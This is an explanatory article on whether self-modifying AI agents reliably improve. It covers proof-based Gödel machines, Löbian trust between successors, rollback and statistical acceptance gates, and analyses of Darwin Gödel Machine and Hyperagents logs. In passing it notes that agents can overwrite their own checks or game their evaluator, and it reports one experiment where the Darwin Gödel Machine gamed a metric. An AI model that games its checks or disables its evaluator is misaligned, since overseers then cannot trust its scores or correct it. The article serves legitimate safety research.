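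The system in *Hyperagents* keeps weaker agents in its archive partly to avoid getting stuck, since they may be stepping stones to better ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the archive by removing it, so that each child replaced its parent regardless of its score. Median test accuracy on paper review fell from 71% to zero, although results varied widely between runs, and the median robotics score fell from 0.372 to 0.116. The system without the archive accepted every drop in score, so accepting drops is not enough by itself. The test does not show how much the weaker agents contributed as stepping stones, because removing the archive also prevented the system from returning to a good version. A fairer test of their contribution would compare the full archive with one that keeps only the best agents.

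A rule that rejects every edit that lowers the measured score will reject edits like B, which need time to improve it. Because test scores are noisy, the rule will also reject many small improvements. With a test error of 4 points, an edit that truly gains 1 point will appear to lower the score about 40% of the time.

A safer way to allow drops is to keep the parent intact and let a weaker child continue on a separate branch. The system then risks wasting some extra evaluations instead of losing its best agent, but it still has to decide when to give up on the branch. In the two-edit model, B overtakes the unedited system by the third step, but its lead is then only half a point, far too small for a 128-question test to detect.

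## What would guarantee that no rewrite makes the system worse?

Comparing each rewritten system with the version it came from on a small test cannot guarantee steady improvement. Researchers have worked out three stronger rules, though none guarantees that the score never falls. Under the first, the system must prove that a rewrite helps before making it. Under the second, it undoes any rewrite that does not lead to more reward per unit time. Under the third, it accepts a rewrite only if the rewrite passes a statistical test with a limited chance of error.

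### Proof before the rewrite

The Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the environment, for instance by steering a robot, and may do it poorly. The other, the proof searcher, works through pairs, each containing a candidate rewrite and a proof about it. A rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The proofs start from axioms, which are statements that the machine takes as true. They describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and costs, and whatever people know about the environment. They also define the utility function u. In the standard version, u is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life at time T:

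u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment and r is the reward at each step. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that

u(switch now) > u(do not switch now).

The right-hand side covers everything the machine might do with its present code, including finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost directly. If the utility function can be stated formally and the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. In a relaxed version, the machine may also adopt a rewrite if it proves that doing so will not make things worse.

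Because u includes all future reward, the machine would avoid the mistake in the two-edit example, where edit A raised the score at once but spoiled later edits, and edit B did the opposite. If the reward at each step is the score and the run continues for more than four steps after the edit, B brings more total reward than making no edit, and A brings less. If the run ends sooner, the order is reversed, and A is the right choice.

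The same test applies to rewrites of the proof searcher. A new searcher has to raise u, which includes the results of every rewrite that searcher later makes. The machine therefore doesn't need a separate procedure to supervise changes to its improvement procedure.

### The limits of a proof

Since u is an expectation, a proven rewrite can still make the system worse. Suppose a rewrite has a 90% chance of raising the total reward by 10 and a 10% chance of lowering it by 20. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the machine should make it despite the risk. The theorem would still hold if the designers defined u by the worst case instead, but the machine would probably find fewer rewrites that it could prove useful.

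The guarantee also depends on the axioms being true. If one axiom is that future questions will resemble past ones, and the questions then change, a valid proof can lead to a harmful rewrite. If the axioms contradict one another, the machine can prove any statement, including that a harmful rewrite is useful.

The utility function may not capture what people want either. Schmidhuber considers a task in which the machine earns the most by repeating one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible. A Gödel machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This would count as an improvement under its utility function, but would leave the machine unable to improve itself further.

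A machine that requires proof before each rewrite must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will also miss many provable ones. Schmidhuber points out that the machine needs to prove only which option is better, not by how much. This helps with some rewrites, such as a faster version of a subroutine that gives the same output, but much less with a new prompt for a language model. Whether the prompt gets more maths questions right depends on how the model uses billions of weights to process questions that nobody has written yet, and it is hard to see what a proof about that would look like.

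### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A system that rewrites its own reasoning also needs to trust its successor's reasoning. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem using agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further similar agents, like a repeating pattern of tiles. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, trust for agents that rely on logic means being able to prove that a later agent's conclusions will be true.

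Suppose a parent and its child both reason from the same axioms, T, and each takes an action only after proving from T that it is safe. The parent wants to approve the child without working out all of the child's future actions. It might reason as follows:

1. The child will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action the child takes will be safe.

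The parent cannot prove step 2 from T. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. If T could prove step 2 for every statement, it could prove it for "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. The parent can still approve a particular action by proving for itself that the action is safe, but it can't approve in advance actions that the child hasn't discovered yet. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

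The obstacle is a problem for the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof is a proof that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher will be worth the small effort of making the change. But a faster searcher is useful only if the rewrites it later proves useful really are useful, and showing this seems to require something like step 2.

One way around the obstacle is to give the parent stronger axioms than the child. If the parent reasons from T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, it can trust a child that reasons from T alone. The child can then trust only a successor with still weaker axioms, so the system's reasoning gets weaker with each generation. Alternatively, the parent could check only that the child applies the same proof rule, without claiming that the rule is sound. The system could then rewrite everything except its logic, which people would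 have to vouch for.

A third approach uses probability instead of proof. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, since such an agent can be very confident in its successor without proving it sound. He did not show that these agents would keep their properties as they modified themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. It covers several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best in advance instead of choosing again after each observation. These agents are idealised and very different from a program that edits its own prompts.

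### Undoing edits that did not pay off

The success-story algorithm evaluates a self-modification by what happens afterwards. In *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997), the learner saves the old values before each change on a stack, a list with the newest entry on top. It periodically checks whether its modifications have helped, starting with the newest.

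Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t. For a modification made at time t₁, the reward per unit time since then is (R(t) − R(t₁)) / (t − t₁). After each check, these rates have to rise from the oldest surviving modification to the newest, and the oldest has to beat the average over the learner's whole life:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

If the newest modification fails, the learner restores the saved values and tests the one below it in the same way.

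For example, suppose a learner has a total reward of 50 at time 100, an average of 0.50 per unit time. It made one edit at time 40, when its total reward was 15, and another at time 80, when its total reward was 40.

| | Reward since then | Time since then | Rate | Has to beat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit at time 80 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.583 | Undone |
| Edit at time 40 | 35 | 60 | 0.583 | 0.50 | Kept |

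The rate since the later edit only matches the lifetime average and is lower than the rate since the earlier edit, so the learner undoes the later edit. If the learner then earns only 2 more by time 160, it undoes the earlier edit too, because the rate since time 40 drops to 37/120, or 0.308, which is below the lifetime average of 52/160, or 0.325.

The algorithm guarantees that, after each check, every surviving modification was followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward, measured up to that check. This guarantee holds in any environment, but it does not establish that the modification caused the increase. The learner has only one stretch of experience by which to judge each modification. A harmful modification may survive if the tasks happen to get easier after it, and the learner may undo a good one if they get harder. A learner that never modifies itself also satisfies the guarantee.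 Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm guarantees neither a continual rise in reward nor the best possible policy.

Comparing the present with the past also fails to detect lost opportunities. The algorithm would keep edit A, as simple rollback does, because the score stays above its old level. It would also keep edit B, which simple rollback would undo, as long as the first check came a few steps later, when the edit's benefits had begun to show.

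Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm on a learner that searched for short programs to reach up to seven goals in a maze. After each success, a fixed rule made the instructions in the successful program more likely in later searches. When the learner carried its experience over to each new set of goals, it needed about 1.82 million steps in total without the algorithm and 873,000 with it. The algorithm kept only about 6% of the modifications. After the learner overfitted to the shortest solution for the fifth goal, time passed without enough new reward, and the algorithm undid some of the modifications that had caused the overfitting. This sped up the search for the sixth goal.

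In another experiment, the learner could also change how it learned. It ran programs built from simple instructions, one of which altered the probabilities of instructions, including its own. By practising on progressively harder functions, it learned to compute (x + y − z)⁸ in about 100 million trials, while random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. The learner undid all but about 200 of its roughly 500,000 self-modifications. The result is impressive for 1997, but the comparison with random search does not show how well the same learner would have done without undoing self-modifications.

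The learner's own instructions also influenced when the next check took place. This gives slow-acting edits time to improve results, but a faulty edit could delay its own removal. Restoring the old settings also does not reverse what the learner has already done to its environment after a bad edit, such as deleting someone's files.

### Statistical tests with a shared error budget

The Statistical Gödel Machine requires evidence of improvement instead of proof. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that formal proofs are unattainable in machine learning, where results are noisy and depend on many variables. In this design, one component proposes a change, and another runs the old and new versions under matching random conditions. A gate accepts the change only if the evidence is strong enough.

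One version of the gate uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. Suppose n paired comparisons each give a difference between a and b, and the gate allows a probability δ of error. It accepts the change only if this lower bound is above zero:

average difference − (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

If each comparison is a single question that either version can get right or wrong, a rewrite with an average gain of 5 points needs about 2,400 questions to pass this test at δ = 5%.

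The risk of accepting a harmful edit grows with the number of tests, even if the error in each test is limited. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a harmful edit, 20 independent tests of harmful edits have a 64% chance of passing at least one. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total error budget and divide it among the tests. The probability that any harmful edit passes is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so it stays within the budget even if the tests are not independent.

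The simplest option is to divide the budget equally across rounds. Wu and colleagues also use a harmonic schedule, which gives round t a share proportional to 1/t. With a total budget of 10% and six rounds, the first round gets 4.1%, the second 2.0% and the sixth 0.7%. Another version uses the budget only for proposals that reach a full confirmation test, because most fail a quick screening. A failed confirmation still uses up its share.

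The default gate works like a series of bets. The system starts with a stake of 1, which grows when the new version does better and shrinks when it does worse. If the new version is no better on average, the stake has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The system can therefore check results as they arrive and stop early. But the original algorithm carries the stake over from one edit to the next, which breaks the guarantee because winnings from a good edit could push a harmful one over the 1/δ threshold. In their later analysis, Wu and colleagues start each test with a new stake.

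### What the experiments certified

The original experiments tested changes to the settings used to train image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the gate accepted one change in ten rounds. Accuracy rose from 56.05% to 61.56% in a test with 30 random seeds, and the reported lower bound on the improvement was just above zero.

There is good reason to doubt that this gain was certified. If accuracy differences can range from −100 to +100 points, Hoeffding's bound subtracts about 39 points for 30 pairs at δ = 10%, and the gain was only 5.51 points. The size of the gain is also doubtful, because in the following rounds the version in use scored 57.45%, only 1.4 points above the old one. In a revised version of the paper, Wu and colleagues treat older learning runs as exploratory and no longer count a gain on CIFAR-10, a simpler set of images, as certified.

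On ImageNet-100, a set of larger images, a change in how the system blended training images gained 2.9 points in a quick screening with four seeds. The gain proved spurious in a longer test with 12 seeds, where the changed version scored 72.62% against 76.65% for the existing one, so the gate rejected it. Any sensible comparison would have rejected a version that scored lower, so this result is better evidence for retesting with new seeds than for using an error budget.

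In one of the more informative experiments added in the revised paper, the system adjusted a method for calculating integrals. When it accepted changes after screening alone, 76.5% of runs at one accuracy setting included a harmful change. Adding a confirmation test eliminated the observed errors, but an ordinary 5% test for each change worked as well as the shared budget.

In a simulation of 40 rounds, about 4% of runs with an ordinary 5% test accepted at least one edit that did not help. The shared budget cut this to about 0.2%. Nearly all of these edits had no effect, so the budget prevented very little harm. It lowered the average final utility only slightly, from 1.30 to 1.25, when large improvements were available, but by about three-quarters, from 0.121 to 0.031, when the improvements were smaller.

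The loss arises because each new test gets a smaller share of the budget and so requires stronger evidence. With at most 512 observations per test, one small but real improvement had a 24% chance of passing at the first confirmation, 5% at the tenth and 1% at the fortieth. Wu and colleagues calculate that, under the same limits, no test could raise the chance at the tenth confirmation above about 15%.

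They also prove that if each test can supply only a limited amount of evidence, a system with this kind of finite budget will eventually stop accepting edits. This happens because the chances of success add up to a finite total, much as in Rudolph's result for evolution strategies that shrink their steps too quickly. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the system will stop accepting edits, and it does not cover every way of controlling errors.

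A looser gate would accept any edit that doesn't make the system worse by more than a small margin. It would pass more good edits, but the losses could accumulate. With a margin of 1 point, 20 accepted edits could lower the system's score by 20 points.

Wu and colleagues tested proposals that were preset or random changes to a few settings. The procedure that generated the proposals stayed fixed, and none of the tests used an agent built on a language model. The gate can in principle be applied to an editable procedure, but if it measured the score immediately, it would still favour edit A over edit B.

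### Assumptions that current agents break

All three methods depend on a measure of success that captures what people care about. The Gödel machine uses its utility function, the success-story algorithm uses reward, and the statistical gate uses a declared score. None can detect a loss that its measure leaves out, including one caused by an agent that games its evaluator. Most current agents score only the task policy, so they can miss a loss in the improvement procedure.

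The methods also need past evidence to remain relevant. The Gödel machine's axioms must describe the future environment correctly, the success-story algorithm assumes that edits that have helped so far will keep helping, and the statistical gate needs representative tests. Current agents often reuse a small set of tasks to choose among many edits. Wu and colleagues show that a system can safely reuse a fixed pool of tasks if it draws a fresh random sample from the pool after settling on each new version. Rerunning the same 128 questions after every edit does not meet this condition. Even with fresh samples, the guarantee covers only performance on the pool, and this may improve when performance on new tasks does not.

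Finally, the checking mechanism has to keep working. The Gödel machine can rewrite its own proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The success-story algorithm and the statistical gate need a fixed mechanism that edits cannot disable. Gödel Agent lacks this protection because it can overwrite its own checks. Hyperagents has a fixed evaluator and archive but applies no confidence test to the children it stores.

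Self-modification can also change the conditions of the test. For example, an agent that gets better at finding work online may start to receive harder jobs, so its results on old jobs become a poor guide. According to Wu and colleagues, SEA, a 2026 agent design, builds on their gate and applies such tests to a broader agent loop, but it has not been proven safe when the agent's own changes shift the distribution of situations it encounters.

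## What does a single self-edit usually do to the score?

Current agents don't meet the assumptions behind these guarantees, so their edits aren't guaranteed to improve them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a coding agent more than doubled its scores by editing its own code for 80 rounds. Rong He later examined each edit in the system's public logs and found that the average edit changed the score very little.

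### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system starts with one simple coding agent built around a language model whose weights never change. The agent has a tool for running shell commands and a tool for editing files, which can only replace a whole file at a time. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. It picks one of the tasks that the parent failed, and a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's log, its attempted solution and the results of hidden tests. o1 then proposes one general improvement to the agent, worded as a request to a programmer.
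3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it does well enough. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, the strongest agents go on to a total of 200 tasks.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

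w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the agent's score and n is how many working children it has. An agent that scores 50% and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as an agent that scores 20% and has none. The system therefore favours good agents but keeps returning to neglected ones.

Self-edits can change how well the agent writes code, including the code for its next self-edit. Most of the improvement procedure stays fixed, because self-edits cannot change the archive, the tests, the instructions given to o1 or the rule that picks parents.

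On SWE-bench, the starting agent scored 20.0% and the best of its descendants 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the best descendant 30.7%. The useful edits let the agent view part of a file and replace a single passage, try again if its solution was empty or changed only the test files, and have a model choose among several attempts. The line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench included two children that scored below their parents.

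The Polyglot figures are for the full benchmark. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14% to 38%. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the winner's curse probably explains much of the difference between 38% on those tasks and 30.7% on the full benchmark.

The gains were still real, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, without using Polyglot tasks in its search. Zhang and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had memorised hidden tests. However, The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* describes a separate experiment in which the system did game a metric.

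Gains on the tasks that guide the search may not transfer to other benchmarks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its score on the SWE-bench Pro tasks that guided the search rose from 60.0% to 86.7%, but its scores on two other benchmarks fell by about a point.

### The average edit

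The logs cover three versions of the system. In the full version, each parent edits itself. In the fixed-editor version, the starting agent edits every parent. In the version without an archive, the system always edits its latest working agent. The analysis compares each working child with its parent on the tasks that both attempted.

| SWE-bench run | Working edits | Mean change in points | Standard deviation | Best score |
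|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39 | +1.1 | 7.2 | 50% |
| Fixed editor | 24 | −0.7 | 6.9 | 39% |
| No archive | 25 | +0.1 | 3.3 | 23% |

A typical edit in the full system broke 6 of 58 tasks and repaired 7. If the score changes follow a bell curve, about 44% of working edits lowered the measured score. With edits like these, almost any long trial will include a temporary drop, as 92% of the Gödel Agent trials did.

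With only 39 edits, the 95% confidence interval for the average change is wide, from about −1.2 to +3.4 points. An average of +3 would be a large effect, since ten such edits in a row would add 30 points. Comparing children with their parents also tends to understate an edit's effect, because the winner's curse inflates only the parents' scores.

An independent experiment also found an average change close to zero. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o edit simple coding agents, with twelve runs per model on each of two benchmarks. They scored the agents on held-out tasks, which avoids inflated parent scores. When they took the first working proposal without ranking, the edited agent's average score was within 0.6 points of the starting agent's for both models on both benchmarks.

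But the edits differed in quality. Darzi and colleagues fitted a simple formula to 96 edits they had already scored, then used it to choose among eight new proposals using only the text of the code changes. The chosen edits beat the starting agent by 1 to 3 points on average. So the average effect of an edit can be near zero even when some edits are good and a system could learn to recognise them.

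In one experiment, most of the first edits raised the score substantially. Ren and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash make seven separate edits to the same starting agent, which solved 60.0% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. Six of the edited agents scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and one scored 3.3%. Even with that failure, the edited agents averaged at least 7 points more than the starting agent.

Later gains were smaller. Ren and colleagues' method combines compatible parts of several edits into one new version without using task scores. The first such version scored 81.7%. The next four raised the score by a total of only 5 points, and two of them lowered it. The average gain was just over a point per update, close to the average in He's table.

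The early gains may also have come from fixing a fault that mattered mainly on SWE-bench Pro. In another run, the system tried one edit per round and kept it if the code passed basic checks. Its final agent scored 81.7% on SWE-bench Pro but the same as the starting agent on the other two benchmarks. An average edit seems to raise the score a lot while the agent has an obvious fault, and very little after that.

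### How selection can turn neutral edits into progress

If the average edit barely changes the score, one possible explanation for the rise from 20% to 50% is that the edits vary widely in their effect and the system builds mostly on the good ones.

The run without an archive shows what happens when a system does not select by score. Each working child replaces its parent, so the measured score after K working edits is

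s(K) = s(0) + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ(K) + ε(K),

where s(0) is the starting score, each δ is the true effect of one edit and ε(K) is the error in the latest test. Errors in earlier tests drop out because they had no influence on which agent survived.

If the average edit adds μ points, the expected score after K edits is s(0) + Kμ. With μ = 1, 25 working edits would take the agent from 20% to about 45%. The actual run started at 20% and never passed 23.3% in 80 rounds.

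He simulated this run with different values of μ. If every edit has the same effect, a run this flat has less than a 5% chance of occurring once μ reaches about 0.1 points. If the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, that threshold rises to about 0.45 points, because a few bad edits can then keep the score flat even when the average effect is positive. Under these assumptions, an average gain of more than half a point per edit doesn't fit the run.

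This limit applies only to edits by weak agents. Every agent that made edits in the run scored 23.3% or less, so the run provides little evidence about the edits a much better agent would make.

Selection can raise the score substantially even when the average edit has no effect. Suppose the effects of edits have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6.4 points, and a system makes five children at a time and keeps the best. The best of five will score about 7.4 points higher than the parent on average, so four rounds, or 20 children, would gain about 30 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less efficient because its tests are noisy and it spreads its edits over many parents, but it had 39 working children rather than 20.

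He simulated the real system in more detail, including its rules for picking parents, its share of working children and an estimate of its test error. The simulated edits had an average effect of zero. In 2,000 simulated runs of the full system, the median best score was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. With the fixed editor, the simulated median was 44% and the real score was 39%. Without an archive, they were 24% and 23%.

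The close match shows that selection could be enough to produce the observed rise. It does not show that the edits lacked skill, for several reasons:

- He took the spread of the edits, the share of working children and the test error from the same runs that the simulation reproduces, so the match is not an independent prediction. Without an archive, the simulated edits had no real effect at all, which guaranteed a nearly flat line.
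- Luck produces very different results from one simulated run to the next. The middle 90% of the full system's runs had best scores between 37% and 65%, so edits with a modest positive average would fit the real run too.
- The system scored each agent only once, so the logs cannot separate an edit's effect from test error directly. He estimated the error from the run without an archive by assuming that its edits had no effect. The full system's agents scored higher and may have had more borderline tasks, which would make their scores noisier. The true effects would then vary by less than 6.4 points, and selection would have less to work with.
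- An average effect of zero already takes skill. Random changes to a program's text would nearly always break it, while these edits added new features and broke about as many tasks as they repaired.

The paper has only one author and is too recent for others to have had much time to check it. But the logs and analysis code are public, and the code includes a script that recomputes the paper's figures. Retesting a few dozen of the archived agents would show how much of the spread is noise.

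### Does an edit repair the failure that prompted it?

Another test of skill is whether an edit fixes the task that o1 diagnosed. Simply counting repairs would be misleading, because a good edit might fix many tasks regardless of which one o1 had seen. To account for this, he used the fact that the system picks the failed task at random.

Suppose a parent fails 40 tasks and its child solves 4 of them. If the diagnosis did not affect which tasks the edit fixed, the task chosen for diagnosis had a 4 in 40, or 10%, chance of being among them. Adding up these chances over all the edits gives the number of chosen tasks we would expect to be fixed by chance. The idea comes from a 1943 experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, who tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or regardless of it.

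The 145 edits from all six runs repaired the chosen task 12 times, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. They repaired 8.3% of the chosen tasks and 11.6% of the parents' other failures. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the diagnosis probably did not make repair less likely. If the diagnosis had made repair 8 percentage points more likely, the test would have had about a 90% chance of detecting the effect, but it could have missed a benefit of one or two points.

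The system prompts o1 for a general improvement instead of a fix for one task, so this is less damning than it sounds. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. The coding agent that carries out the proposal never receives the failed task. Even a useful edit would score zero on this test if it removed a problem common to all the failures.

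On SWE-bench, the system sometimes skips o1's diagnosis and uses a goal its designers wrote, such as avoiding empty solutions. In these runs, those edits changed the score by 0.34 points on average, about the same as the 0.33 points for edits based on o1's diagnoses.

### Aimed repairs in small models

To test whether a model can aim an edit at a specific error, He ran controlled experiments in which small open models rewrote their own instructions. In the first study, Qwen3-4B was given one question it had got wrong, along with the correct answer. Of 27 working rewrites of a sound set of instructions, 14 fixed the model's answer to that question, compared with 7.6 expected by chance, so the model could clearly aim its edits. But the rewrites lowered the overall score by 19 points on average, and only 4 of the 27 scored higher than the original.

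Whether an edit helps overall depends on how many correct answers it breaks. If an agent fails F of N questions, and an edit repairs a share r of the failures and breaks a share b of the correct answers, the change in score is

[rF − b(N − F)] / N.

With the sound instructions, the system answered 37 of 180 questions wrong. The average rewrite corrected 28% of these answers, about 10, but made 31% of the 143 correct answers wrong, about 44. In a second version, He planted faulty rules in the instructions, such as rounding every arithmetic result to the nearest ten, which raised the number of wrong answers to 84. The average rewrite then corrected 21 answers and made 11 correct ones wrong, and the score rose by 5.4 points.

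The formula also shows why progress slows as an agent gets better, even if its edits are as good as before, because there are fewer failures to repair and more correct answers to break. If r stayed at 28% and b at 31%, edits would help an agent scoring below about 47% and harm one scoring above it.

About half of the 19-point loss came from answers that were cut off or in the wrong format. In a second study, He put the format instructions where the model could not edit them, and the average loss on sound instructions fell to one point or less on held-out questions. Designers can therefore prevent much of the damage by keeping the format instructions out of the editable part.

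The second study also confirmed that relevant feedback can matter. Qwen3-4B fixed its failure on a question 20 percentage points more often when it saw that failure than when it saw another of the same type. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance. There was no difference for an agent that answered questions about a shop by writing short programs, because failures of the same type shared a cause and either one revealed it.

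Repeated edits followed the same pattern. Qwen3-4B made eight edits in a row, and each was kept unless it lowered the score on a separate set of questions. Held-out accuracy rose by 13 to 15 points when the instructions contained a planted rule, and by less than a point when they didn't. These models are far smaller than the ones that edit coding agents, and the planted faults are artificial, so the effect sizes won't carry over. But the result fits the large first gains and small later ones that Ren and colleagues saw.

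### Does self-improvement compound?

Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the rise to gains that build on one another, because they expect a better coder to be better at editing itself. Their main evidence is that the full system reached 50% on SWE-bench and 38% on the Polyglot search tasks, while the version with a fixed editor reached 39% and 28%.

The log analysis by He gives little sign that better agents make more valuable edits. In the full SWE-bench run, a parent that scored 10 points higher made edits worth about 1.5 points less, though the true difference could be slightly positive. Each parent edits itself, and a better parent has less to fix, so this result doesn't show that better agents are worse editors.

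Better agents seem to produce more children that work. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts gave a working child when the agent edited itself, against 33% when the starting agent made every edit. Between the first and second halves of the run, the share rose from 43% to 55% with self-editing and fell from 42% to 23% with the starting agent as editor. On Polyglot, the shares were 75% with self-editing and 23% with the starting agent. The starting agent apparently had more trouble editing its descendants as their code changed, while agents that edited themselves did not.

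Self-editing alone does not bring this benefit. Zhang and colleagues report that when an agent edited itself without an archive, only 32.5% of its attempts worked, the same share as for the fixed editor, and it never became much better at coding. This supports a limited form of compounding, in which better coders break their own code less often. The benefit is capped, because a system that starts with a 43% success rate can multiply its number of working children by at most about 2.3.

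In He's simulation, this difference explains much of the gap between the two systems. The simulated edits were about equally good in both, but the full system's median best score was 7 points higher, mainly because it had more working children to select from. The gap between the real systems was 11 points.

But the real gap comes from one run of each system on SWE-bench. If real runs varied as much as the simulated ones, two runs of the same system would differ by 11 points or more about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, and it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If those runs varied as much as the simulated SWE-bench runs, three of them would agree that closely only about 7% of the time. The simulation may therefore overstate how much scores vary by chance, although scores on Polyglot could also vary less than on SWE-bench.

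Later work also casts doubt on using an agent's coding score to judge how well it will improve itself. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as addressing a mismatch between the two. Testing whether better coders are also better editors would require having agents of different coding ability edit the same agent, which the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs never did.

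## Does rewriting the improvement procedure produce a better improver?

*Hyperagents* comes closer than the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs to showing whether a system can get better at modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with a version whose improvement procedure stayed fixed. They also took improvement procedures from finished runs and applied them to a task they had not been used on before.

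### Editable and frozen procedures

The starting agent is deliberately crude. Its task policy sends the task to a language model once and returns the reply. Its improvement procedure is a language model that can run commands and edit files, and is prompted in one sentence to modify any part of the code. The procedure also receives the location of past evaluation results, but no instruction to read them.

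Each run lasted 100 iterations and covered paper review and robotics reward design together, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing the edits. In the frozen version, every edit used the starting procedure, but the task policy could still change and the archive still grew. In the version without an archive, the procedure could change, but each child replaced its parent. Zhang and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, once with its original instructions for improving coding agents and once with instructions they rewrote for the new tasks.

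| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Frozen procedure | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

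Each score except the starting agent's is the median of five runs on test tasks, with a 95% bootstrap interval. Zhang and colleagues computed the interval by drawing five results at random from the five runs, allowing repeats, and taking the median, 1,000 times. With so few runs, the worst run is the median in about 6% of draws, so the interval stretches from the worst run to the best.

The editable procedure helped. On both tasks, the worst run of the full system beat the best run with a frozen procedure and the best run without an archive. If two systems were equally good, all five runs of the first would beat all five runs of the second only about once in 250 comparisons.

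How much it helped is harder to judge. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its output was in the wrong format. Based on the agent's own logs, about half the papers appear to have been accepted, so random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. Most of the rise from 0 to 0.71 could therefore come from fixing the format. The frozen procedure did not reliably fix even the format, and its best run scored only 0.13. Zhang and colleagues describe the starting procedure's edits as blind, and a procedure that never looks at the results cannot detect that the format is wrong.

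The format problem also affected the robotics scores. An agent that got none of its first ten papers right also missed the rest of its robotics evaluation, so the frozen system had less information for choosing parents. The frozen system's best robotics run and the best run without an archive both scored 0.348, the same as a robot that merely stands tall.

The frozen procedure was a weak baseline because nobody had tried to make it good. The customised Darwin Gödel Machine is a stronger one. The full system had a higher median on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant, and five runs per system could be too few to detect a moderate difference. In coding, for which the original Darwin Gödel Machine was designed, the full system improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the whole Polyglot benchmark, while the original had improved from 14.2% to 30.7%. By editing itself, the system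 turned a poor improvement procedure into one roughly as good as people had written by hand, but there is no good evidence that it produced a better one.

### What the procedure added to itself

In one simple but important change, the procedure began to read the evaluation files before editing and to put a summary of them in its own prompt. It also added a record of every version's score, a file of notes for later edits, and a warning for when one answer dominated the results. In one case, the task policy accepted 99% of papers and judged 49% of them correctly. After the warning and a correction, accuracy rose to 63%.

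Another edit made the procedure's advice depend on the number of iterations left. It suggested fundamental changes when more than five remained, and bug fixes and cautious tuning when two or fewer remained. This is sensible because an edit like B in the two-edit example helps only if enough steps remain. Zhang and colleagues had not asked for any of these features.

A notes file does not solve any tasks, so a system that kept only immediate gains might have discarded it. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the lineages that led to the best agents included lower-scoring versions, which is further evidence that a temporary drop can be part of a successful trial.

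### The regression at generation 66

The notes file also recorded the drop in paper-review accuracy described earlier. Its entries, together with a summary that the agent wrote, give more than the accuracy of each version:

| Generation | Accuracy | Papers accepted | Good papers accepted | Bad papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% | 38% | 88% |
| 64 | 61% | 53% | 64% | 58% |
| 66 | 52% | 94% | 96% | 8% |

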